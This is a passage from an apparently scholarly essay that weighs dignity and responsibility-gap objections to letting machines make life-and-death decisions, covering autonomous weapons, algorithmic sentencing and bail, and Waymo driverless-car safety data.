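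Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) surveys the main arguments that such weapons violate human dignity, including those of the philosopher Peter Asaro and of Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings. One complaint is that the drone reduced the lieutenant to data. In Inter Press Service's *Enabling Machines to Make Life and Death Decisions Is Morally Unjustifiable* (2025), the Stop Killer Robots campaign explains that autonomous weapons process sensor data or follow "target profiles" programmed beforehand. Heyns believed that reducing people to data fails to respect their intrinsic value. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who accept that machines sometimes kill people by accident but write that to program a robot to kill someone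 "is to treat a rational being as if it were merely an object".

The lieutenant might also complain that nobody weighed his life before ending it. Asaro holds a similar view, and Robert Sparrow has developed a version of it. According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow holds that fighting justly means having a relationship with the people one attacks and acknowledging what makes them legitimate targets. If a robot selects them, he says, nobody has really decided whether they should live or die.

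The last complaint is that the drone would never show mercy, whereas the rifleman might have seen how young the lieutenant was and let the truck pass.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* states what opponents of the weapons would have to find: a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. The complaints don't seem to identify one, because older weapons give the lieutenant much the same grounds for complaint:

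| Weapon | Did anyone consider this particular man? | Could anyone still have spared him? |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle at close range | Probably | Yes, until the shot |
| Shell fired at a road | No | Not once it was in the air |
| Landmine | No | No |
| Autonomous drone | No | Only if someone could call it back |

Critics of the dignity argument usually follow Birnbacher (2016), who argues in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* roughly that it makes little difference to the people under attack whether a weapon is autonomous. A campaigner can answer that most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, so comparing autonomous weapons with mines may only show that both are wrong. But hardly anyone wants to ban artillery, even though its crews often never see the people they kill. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but are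 not unique in this, and she advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

Sparrow could say that the gunner at least chose the road, while the drone chose the truck, so the machine's agency comes between the commander and the lieutenant. Skerker and colleagues reply with a dilemma. If the drone isn't a full moral agent, it is doubtful that it can break the connection between the commander and his victim. If it is one, it can acknowledge the lieutenant's humanity itself. Their reply is a little hasty, because a landmine has no agency, yet the general who ordered it may never have thought about the person it kills. But this objection only brings Sparrow back to the comparison with mines.

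The complaint about mercy is also weaker than it looks. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, examines whether dignity gives soldiers rights beyond those in the existing laws of war and, as his title suggests, denies that they have a right to mercy. An enemy who hasn't surrendered can hope that a soldier will spare him, but the soldier doesn't wrong him by firing. The lieutenant does lose something if he faces only machines, since a small chance of mercy is worth having even without a right to it. But he also avoids the risk of meeting a soldier who would leave him to burn for fun. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that precise weapons might be better for dignity, because imprecise ones have often left people to die slowly and in misery.

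### Other ways to ground the objection

Despite these problems, some opponents of autonomous weapons want to rely more on dignity. Campaigners have often argued that the weapons can't tell civilians from soldiers, a type of argument that worked against landmines and cluster bombs. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that this argument makes the weapons acceptable once they can tell the difference, and recommend putting dignity first. They are right about the risk, and sensors have improved since. But philosophers can't agree on whether the weapons violate dignity, so the proposal replaces a clear claim that may become false with a disputed one that engineers can't refute.

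Skerker and colleagues instead base their argument on what soldiers owe each other. They argue that people who join an army give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, or at least to agents who understand the value of a life. A commander can't pass that permission on to a machine, just as a patient's consent to surgery by her doctor doesn't allow a porter to operate. An army that sends an autonomous weapon therefore breaks the contract between soldiers and disrespects the enemy, they conclude. This argument does distinguish the drone from the shell, because a human gunner fires the shell.

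It is less clear that soldiers ever agreed to this. Conscripts didn't agree to anything, and Skerker and colleagues leave aside the harder argument needed to include them. They mainly want to explain why so many people find killer robots grotesque, and they don't expect to convince sceptics. A volunteer might also sensibly prefer a contract that allowed these machines, if they were less likely than human troops to kill soldiers who were trying to surrender.

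Haiden, in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, thinks the real issue is the weapons' lack of consciousness rather than their inability to think. He finds that the main arguments fail to show that a killing by something non-conscious necessarily violates dignity, and he treats the dispute as one about how we express respect. This seems the most promising way to understand the objection. A family who put their grandmother's body out with the rubbish would insult her, although she couldn't feel it and the rubbish men might handle her gently. Sending a machine to kill people may likewise express contempt for them. But what an action expresses depends partly on custom, which varies between societies and over time. This argument can therefore show that using the weapons is wrong in a society that sees their use as contemptuous, but not that it must always be wrong.

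### Refused treatment and prison terms

The complaint about data would apply well beyond weapons. The UK's liver score uses only 16 facts about a patient, and a benefits computer may use only what is on a claimant's form. Governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some right to have a person review important decisions by algorithms, according to *The right to human decision*. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considers whether such a right can be justified by accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning or the effects on society, and finds that none of them supports a general right.

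Contrary to the usual assumption about dignity, Huq thinks people's sense of integrity may in many cases be safer if no one looks at them at all. Someone who goes before an official in a crowded welfare office or criminal court may have to hear a powerful stranger discuss her failings in public. He may rank her in minutes, or simply dislike her. A woman who has to describe her incontinence across a desk to get a disability payment might well find it more dignified to type the answer into a computer that can't be disgusted.

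He also doubts that people have a right to take part in a decision for its own sake. Most criminal defendants exercise their rights by choosing a lawyer to speak for them. The proceedings often baffle them, so a court can be as much of a black box to them as an algorithm. Cary Coglianese adds, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, that people sometimes prefer to avoid officials and sales staff. eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who have used the process are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

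Having a person involved can prevent mistakes. Huq repeats the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. This is a good reason to let people appeal, but it concerns accuracy rather than dignity. A better background check would also have helped her, and she would hardly have felt more respected if an official had made the same error by hand.

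Huq rejects mercy as a basis for the right because nobody is entitled to mercy, and Zając rejects it for much the same reason. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, meaning one that is accurate and also takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments of this type, which start from how badly people decide. They hold that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees. He limits his case to decisions that depend on prediction, and accepts that a person might legitimately complain if an algorithm settled a question of "normative reasoning", or what ought to happen.

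That exception could be large. Courts can use a machine to predict how likely a defendant is to miss his court date, and if a legislature has fixed the risk at which they may detain people, a machine that applies the rule leaves the moral question with the legislature. To set a prison term, however, a judge has to decide how much punishment the defendant deserves. In sentencing him, the judge also condemns what he did, and it is doubtful that a machine can condemn anyone. Refusing a patient a liver doesn't condemn her. She can fairly demand that people choose what the score measures, but it is hard to see why they must also calculate it. So the case for a human decision seems stronger for some prison terms than for some decisions about who lives, which would be surprising if the stakes were what mattered.

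### Public aversion to machines

Huq suspects that the demand for a human decision may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that what seems dehumanizing today may seem sensible to our children. At present the preference is strong. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), ran nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read about either a person or a computer and rated how acceptable it was for that person or computer to make the decision, from 1 to 5:

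| Decision | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The last row matters most for the dignity argument, because participants still preferred the doctor when the computer had made the same choice and the child recovered. The descriptions of the failed surgery and the drone strike were slanted, since they called the computer "totally lacking in emotional compassion". But the gap was almost as large when Bigman and Gray repeated the drone study without that phrase. Participants thought that computers could think to some extent but hardly feel, and these beliefs statistically explained part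 of the aversion. The computer did not become significantly more acceptable when it had an expressive voice and described its emotions.

People were much more willing to accept a computer as an adviser than as the decision-maker. Of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and four wanted the computer to decide. The computer's success rate also mattered when participants could compare it with the doctor's. When both succeeded 75 percent of the time, 7 percent of participants chose the computer, but when the computer succeeded 95 percent of the time, 72 percent did. When each participant read about only the doctor or only the computer, a higher success rate made no significant difference.

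Kramer and colleagues also reported in 2018 that people will choose a machine that does better. In 2025 Myers and Everett found that people trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones even when the advice was identical. That helps to explain how people can rate a model's advice highly in one study and reject machines' moral decisions in another, because Aharoni's participants didn't know that a machine had written what they were praising. Bigman and Gray's participants also answered before ChatGPT existed. The studies did not test whether people dislike machines making other kinds of decisions as much, or whether people in countries such as Japan feel the same way.

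Surveys like these can't show that delegation is wrong, just as widespread fear of vaccines doesn't show that vaccines are dangerous. They are somewhat relevant to the version of the dignity argument that concerns respect, because whether something is an insult depends partly on how people take it. If nearly everyone regards a machine's verdict as degrading, a government that knows this and uses one anyway shows them some disrespect. But most participants dropped their objection in exchange for a 20-point improvement in a child's chances, which suggests that they didn't consider it absolute. They were also deciding about somebody else's child, and nobody asked what the child would have wanted.

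Giving in to the aversion can lead to worse decisions. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which of the city's water pipes were defective. In 2018, Huq recounts, the city stopped using it under pressure from residents and let people decide where to dig. Digging then turned up defective pipes far less often.

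## Who is responsible when a system's decision kills or harms

Even people who think a machine could judge well and that its verdicts insult nobody may want someone to answer for a decision that goes wrong. A responsibility gap would leave them with nobody they could fairly blame.

In 1999 Sony began selling AIBO, a robot dog that could learn words and new ways of walking. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), imagined an advanced version that experiments with its gait, finds that galloping makes its battery last longer, and runs into a small child. The child's parents might want someone to blame, someone to pay the doctor, and someone to explain why it happened. Meeting one of these demands may leave the others unmet. Where liability law allowed it, a court could make Sony pay even if nobody there had done anything wrong. An engineer could explain what the dog had learned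 without deserving any blame. Philosophers who claim to have closed the responsibility gap have often met only one of the three demands.

### Control and knowledge

It is usually fair to blame someone for an outcome only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Matthias argues that the operating instructions for an ordinary machine determine who is responsible. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no buyer expects that. Occasionally nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, the technician is not to blame and society pays for the loss.

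A system that learns can weaken both control and knowledge for everyone involved:

| | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The system can change its own behaviour after she has finished with it | She can test it but may be unable to read what it has learned |
| Operator | It may act too fast for her to step in | No manual can list everything it will do |
| Commander | He sets the task, but the weapon picks the targets | He doesn't know whom it will find or attack |

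Matthias describes how programmers have lost control as programming techniques have changed. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can find the line that caused an error. A neural network learns from examples and stores the result as a large table of numbers, so its makers have to infer what it has learned from how it behaves. With reinforcement learning, a system can keep learning by trial and error while people are using it, so it has to make errors. Matthias's example is a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it can't predict that particular wait.

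He concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for what they do. Society must either stop using them, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

This doesn't apply to every system that decides over lives. The UK's liver score doesn't change between updates, and researchers have been able to work out why it ranks younger patients low. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. A healthy patient whom it diagnoses with cancer is harmed by a trade-off that people made deliberately, so she can question them about it.

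Matthias also infers too quickly that an unpredictable system is uncontrolled. He dismisses statistics on the lifts' usual performance because they don't guarantee that any one journey will go well. But people are often responsible for risks whose results they can't predict. A drunk driver is responsible for the risk he creates, even though he doesn't know whether he will hit anyone.

### Sparrow's argument by elimination

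The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied the problem to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they don't justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues roughly as follows:

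1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. For the deaths of the surrendering soldiers, the candidates are the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine's choice came from what it learned later.
4. The officer is not responsible if the machine really chose its own target.
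5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. Therefore nobody is responsible, and armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect. If no one accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin", and the dead soldiers' families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. Responsibility also matters practically, because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. He allows that accidents happen in any war, but he rejects weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

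He considers whether we could punish the machine by docking its wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. None of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that would make us feel we owed it something if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. An army that sent it to war would have to mourn it like any other soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

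Sparrow's treatment of the officer is harder to accept. We hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, so it seems we could also hold them responsible for a drone that picks the wrong target. Sparrow replies that an autonomous drone can't just be an unpredictable one, because armies want smart weapons for their reliability. The drone could choose otherwise in some stronger sense, though he admits that this sense "must remain somewhat mysterious". He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but don't understand their actions well enough to deserve punishment.

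The comparison explains how a gap is possible, but it arguably also weakens his argument. Most people would consider a commander who sends children to kill among those most to blame, even if he didn't choose their victims. Surely only part of the commander's guilt comes from what he does to the children.

Sparrow also accepts that the weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so his argument was about future machines. He says the officer could simply be held responsible for those too, but that this risks punishing the officer for something he couldn't control. Using these future weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer.

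### Blame for taking the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander has more control than Sparrow thinks. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if he can give an order such that:

1. if he gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
2. if he didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound at noon. He controls whether the compound is bombed, even if no person is flying the drone. Now suppose he orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it destroys a truck. In similar situations the same order might have led it to attack a tank, or nothing, so he doesn't control whether the truck is destroyed. He does control whether the drone flies a patrol in which it will hit some target or none. Himmelreich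 calls this a probabilistic outcome, and thinks controlling it gives the commander as much control as responsibility requires.

He gives the example of a killer whose machine picks one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. In another example, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers after an injured climber, knowing the danger, and both the climber and a ranger die. She may have decided well, but she still has to justify the decision and perhaps apologise.

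The drone case is much more like the rescue than the killing, because the result is murder whichever victim the killer's machine picks, while most of what a patrolling drone might do is lawful. The rescue example shows only that the leader must answer for the risk she took. Himmelreich accepts this limit, saying that whether a commander deserves blame depends on the evidence he had and whether he was reckless.

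So Himmelreich has found someone who owes an explanation, though it may not be the one the families want. The commander can tell them why he sent the drone, but they will ask why it fired on men with their hands up. If the answer is in a neural network, nobody may be able to tell them. Even the commander's explanation may be hard to get. *Find the Gap* argues that the people inside such systems are often cut off from those the systems harm, and so rarely have to face them.

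Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce its risks is to blame if it injures bystanders, even though she couldn't have predicted what it would do. She is even more clearly to blame if she knew the risk was high or wanted them hurt. Königs concludes that a machine's autonomy never excuses negligence, recklessness or malice. Anyone who believes in responsibility gaps must therefore say which careful behaviour it does excuse, and he thinks nobody has done so.

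Suppose an army tests a drone on 10,000 simulated surrenders and fixes every fault it finds, until the drone makes fewer mistakes than its soldiers. The commander checks the area and sends the drone out, and it bombs men who are surrendering. Nobody was careless, but a soldier who did the same thing knowingly would be a murderer. Königs doesn't deny that such cases might exist. Deploying an unpredictable system isn't necessarily careless, since soldiers are unpredictable too, and armies aren't negligent merely because they send them into battle.

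Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap even here. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises his argument in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*: if we can trace what a machine did to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fit target for blame, the demand for someone to blame has no basis, so there is still no gap.

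This argument is neat, but it wouldn't reassure Sparrow. He can agree that nobody deserves blame once the careful army's drone has killed the men, but he objects that the army chose a way of fighting that would leave nobody to blame for such killings. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the concept of a responsibility gap defective, but proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, about gaps in knowledge and misaligned control. The new terms might make the debate clearer, but they wouldn't change the families' position.

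### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does in a conflict. To fill the responsibility gap, they suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the machines do.

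Having a general freely agree to bear the blame answers one of Sparrow's objections fairly well. He thinks that blaming the officer is unfair to the officer, but a general who has agreed to it has much less to complain of. Having to sign for a drone would probably also make the general more careful, since anyone in that position would want to see the test results. The arrangement works less well if the general orders a captain to sign, because the captain has not freely agreed.

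*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether a person can become responsible for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that she accepts responsibility. People can agree to compensate victims, as insurers do, and can promise in advance to investigate and explain any harm. Blame seems different. If a mother offers to go to prison for her son's burglary, the judge will refuse, because her offer doesn't make her a burglar. Similarly, victims can direct their anger at a general who accepts blame in advance and then takes every precaution, but she hasn't done what they are angry about.

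Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals have an ethical duty to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm. Parents do something similar when their child breaks a neighbour's window. They apologise and pay for the glass even though they didn't break it, and the neighbour would think badly of them if they refused.

### Organisations as culprits

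If no individual can be held responsible, perhaps the army or the company can. Some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, think that a group that can form aims and act on them, which they call a group agent, can be responsible for what it does. A company can pay compensation, use its records to explain what happened, and change its procedures.

Sparrow's test for machines, that only something that can suffer can be responsible, would also rule out companies, since a fine hurts a company's shareholders and perhaps its staff but not the company itself. Yet people often blame companies for oil spills and unsafe medicines, and don't seem to mean only that certain employees behaved badly. Either people are speaking loosely when they do this, or Sparrow's test is too strict.

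If that test is too strict, some machines might pass a looser one. Danaher reports that List has since argued that it may be plausible to treat some AI systems as akin to group agents and give them a form of moral and legal responsibility. This seems least useful for compensation, which is what victims need most. A drone has no money unless somebody sets up a fund for it, and then whoever paid into the fund is really compensating the victims. Blaming the drone could also help its makers avoid responsibility.

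Blaming an organisation doesn't solve what Königs and others call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to assign responsibility to any of them. Königs points out that this problem isn't specific to AI. The hospital that ranked its patients by years of life gained would have had the same problem even if it had calculated the ranking with a formula on paper.

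The law is in some ways ahead of the philosophers. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* notes that courts have long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong, and have doctrines for assigning responsibility when this happens. Legislators can extend these doctrines to machines, and they can also make a manufacturer pay for harm without proof that it was at fault. The payment would compensate the child hurt by the robot dog, but it wouldn't show that anyone had wronged the child.

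### Living with the gap

Königs also argues that if responsibility gaps do occur, they are not very worrying. We can still blame, sue and punish careless programmers and commanders, because a system's autonomy doesn't excuse their carelessness. This is Königs's reply to the fear that they will become careless if nobody can hold them responsible.

He then rejects Sparrow's premise about war. The usual principles of just conduct in war require armies to attack only military targets, to cause no harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means available. A drone could satisfy all of these without anyone being responsible for its actions. Sparrow needs a further principle, that someone must be responsible for each death, and he supports it by saying we owe our enemies respect. Königs replies that an army can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments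 or observing a minute's silence, and that saving even one life matters more than expressing respect.

The minute's silence is not a serious substitute for holding somebody to account, because it doesn't give the families of the surrendering soldiers back their chance to do so. But Königs is right that this loss has to be weighed against others. Suppose an army's soldiers unlawfully kill ten prisoners a year, and it could in principle convict a soldier for each death. With carefully tested drones, two prisoners a year would die and nobody would be to blame. If Sparrow's premise admits no exceptions, it favours using the soldiers even though eight more prisoners would die each year, which would be hard to defend.

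In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne objects to Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. He may be right about the word "gap", but that doesn't show how bad a gap is, and Königs could call it something else.

Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. He starts from tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and whoever decides must fail in one of them. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, lets someone die whatever she does. He says people cope with this by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Handing it to another person only moves the moral and psychological burden, whereas handing it to a machine can reduce it. We get this benefit only if we don't then insist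 on finding someone to blame. Danaher doesn't think this always works, and he says the design of some systems makes tragic choices harder.

His argument is strongest when both options are defensible, because a doctor who chooses reasonably between them deserves no blame. But a coin toss would then relieve her of guilt just as well. A machine is better than a coin only if it has some basis for selecting one patient over another, and somebody has to choose that basis. For liver transplants, a working group chose it, so a doctor who follows the score may feel less guilty, but the working group still has to answer to the patients. There is also a risk that relief from guilt will spread to choices that aren't tragic, such as turning down a valid benefits claim, which an official ought to feel bad about.

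### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, people usually blame someone for a death. Sparrow reports that armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for autonomous weapons, and Himmelreich quotes the US Army's rule that "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". Blaming the wrong person may therefore be a greater risk than blaming no one.

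Matthias designed his cancer example for poor rural areas with no experienced pathologist. He rejects having an expert check each diagnosis as a safeguard, because a clinic with an expert wouldn't need the program. Suppose the clinic asks a nurse to sign the reports instead. She can't read the slides, so her signature adds neither knowledge nor control. But if a healthy patient has part of a lung removed, the nurse's name is on the form. The company can say that a person approved the diagnosis, and so can the health ministry that bought the program and left the clinic without a pathologist.

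Sparrow anticipated a version of this in 2007. He described cockpit software that uses radar data to show the pilot icons marking each object as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if an icon is wrong, he may shoot down his own side. He then seems partly responsible for the mistake. How much blame he deserves depends on whether he had enough time and information to doubt the icon, and on who decided how much of each he would have.

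The Vatican's condition of accountability at every stage would help protect the nurse and the pilot if governments enforced it. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, makes a more detailed proposal. He argues that responsibility for military AI is spread among designers, operators and policymakers, and wants armies to assign named accountability roles. He also proposes audits using tests that developers haven't seen, stricter thresholds for deploying some systems than others, and a NATO standard for evaluating them. He reviews eight cases between 1988 and 2025 and finds that each measure addresses a kind of failure that occurred, but that none is enough alone. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody can rerun the cases with the measures in place. Naming people is also useful only if they have the power to stop a deployment, since otherwise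 they would take the blame for decisions they couldn't prevent.

### The debate with AI weapons in use

Elke Schwarz doubts that measures like these address the central problem. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, a September 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, she writes that despite extensive scholarship on the responsibility gap, nobody has resolved it in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Most effort now goes into "responsible AI", which largely means getting systems to comply with the laws of war, and not everything lawful is ethical. She traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. To be responsible is to answer to other people, which requires treating everyone the violence affects as a human being rather than a data point. She thinks we should ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent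 future, rather than how to make a weapon legal.

The etymology doesn't prove much, but Schwarz is right that an army could fill in every box on a compliance form and still have nobody who felt obliged to face the families. Her question about the future is also useful because it applies to the governments that buy the weapons as well as to whoever launches them. But it is a different question from who is to blame for a particular death.

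The same month, in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow discussed a New York Times report from August that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians in Ukraine. He doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because its makers had designed it to home in on gas tanks and someone had fired it towards a particular service station. He said weapons have been able to do this for a long time. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles until somebody switches on an air defence radar and then crashes into it. He found it hard to worry much about anti-tank mines that can tell a tank from a tractor. It seemed new to him that the Russians had used such a drone, that it ran on a widely available Nvidia chip, and that it had killed civilians.

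Sparrow still wants a ban on autonomous weapons, and he expects armies to hand over more and more targeting decisions unless people stop them. But if he is right about this drone, his argument by elimination doesn't apply to it. Somebody decided that it should attack gas tanks, and somebody chose the service station. Those people had enough control, and could easily have foreseen that civilians might be there. If none of them ever stands trial, it will be because no court can identify them or get hold of them, as has happened with many people who used ordinary artillery.

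## The case for letting machines decide

A government that bans a system can also cause deaths, though hardly anyone asks who is responsible for them. Suppose a country's doctors fail to treat 300 patients a year who then die of sepsis, and a program that decided whom to treat would miss only 200. If the health minister bans the program because she believes a machine shouldn't decide over lives, about 100 more people die each year. Nobody can name them, because nobody knows which of the 300 the program would have caught.

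People who favour delegation argue roughly as follows:

1. Some decisions kill people when they go wrong.
2. For some of these decisions, a machine makes fewer fatal errors than the people who make them now.
3. Keeping that machine out therefore means that more people die.
4. Whoever keeps it out must answer for the extra deaths, unless they have a good enough reason.
5. There is no such reason.
6. Therefore people should let the machine decide.

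The argument doesn't require machines to be neutral, conscious or capable of moral judgement. It only requires them to make fewer fatal mistakes.

Some readers will reject the fourth step because the minister hasn't killed anybody, and letting people die seems less bad than killing them. But it is her job to choose how hospitals treat sepsis, and voters would blame her if she blocked a drug that would save 100 people a year. Those who think a machine's verdict violates the patient's dignity will reject the fifth step, but they then have to say how many deaths they would accept to avoid that violation.

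The second step is a factual claim, and the evidence for it varies a lot in quality. In some studies a machine made the decision, while in others it only gave advice or nobody acted on its output.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas decades before hospitals had AI. For example, a psychiatrist might use a patient's test scores and past admissions to judge whether he will relapse, while a clerk puts the same information into an equation. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies that compared these two methods for a wide range of predictions. The equation was almost always at least as accurate as the expert.

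Formulas often had only a small advantage over clinicians. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

These reviews compared the accuracy of predictions, not what happened to patients when a formula decided their treatment. They are also too old and too general to show that a particular program outperforms a particular doctor today. But they undermine the common assumption that a person who considers a patient individually must predict better than an equation.

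### Bail without the judge

American judges have to guess what a defendant would do if they released him before trial. Mistakes in either direction are harmful. The Minneapolis Fed describes the case of Keith White, who couldn't pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and they are more likely to plead guilty while they are there.

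Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated what would happen if a program's predictions determined who went to jail. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with the same share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, courts could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the program could achieve this while reducing racial disparities. The researchers compared judges' past decisions with hypothetical ones, so the program did not decide or advise in any real case.

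The main difficulty is that courts do not know what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly got around this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The program then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. Court records show how the remaining 80 behaved, because the lenient judge released them. If they committed fewer crimes than the 80 the strict judge released, the program chose better than the strict judge did.

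This comparison can't show what would happen if the program released someone whom even the lenient judge had jailed. Researchers have to estimate his behaviour from that of released defendants with similar records. But if the judge jailed him for something that isn't in the file, such as threatening a witness in the corridor, the estimate would understate the risk of releasing him. A better program wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still lack information about the defendant. A court could get that information by releasing some of these people at random, but few voters would agree to that.

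Defenders can reply that the estimated effects are large enough to matter even if they are somewhat overstated. If crime fell by only half as much as estimated, the drop would still be about 12 percent. But a judge may care about things the program doesn't predict, so beating her on one outcome doesn't show that it decides better overall.

A good result for one program does not show that others work as well. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS, which American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables but predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

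### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless cars provide much better evidence, because the machine does decide when to brake or swerve on a real street, with nobody in the driver's seat. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study from the robotaxi company Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the study's main results as 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

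Waymo stands to gain from such results, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have since reached a similar conclusion. Driverless car companies reported almost every scrape, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. To account for this difference, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They decided that a person would have, or might have, reported only 22 percent of the crashes. Counting only such crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

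The estimate comes from 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and it varies by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

These studies provide less evidence about deaths. Teoh and his co-authors found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for the period, but human drivers could also cover 50 million miles without killing anyone. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about three instead of 58.

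Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than good driving. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers, which left fewer people to be hurt. Somebody was injured in 66 percent of the human-driven crashes Jang compared and 28 percent of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure was 44 percent when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of that difference. They don't explain the 68 percent figure, which counts crashes whether or not anyone was hurt.

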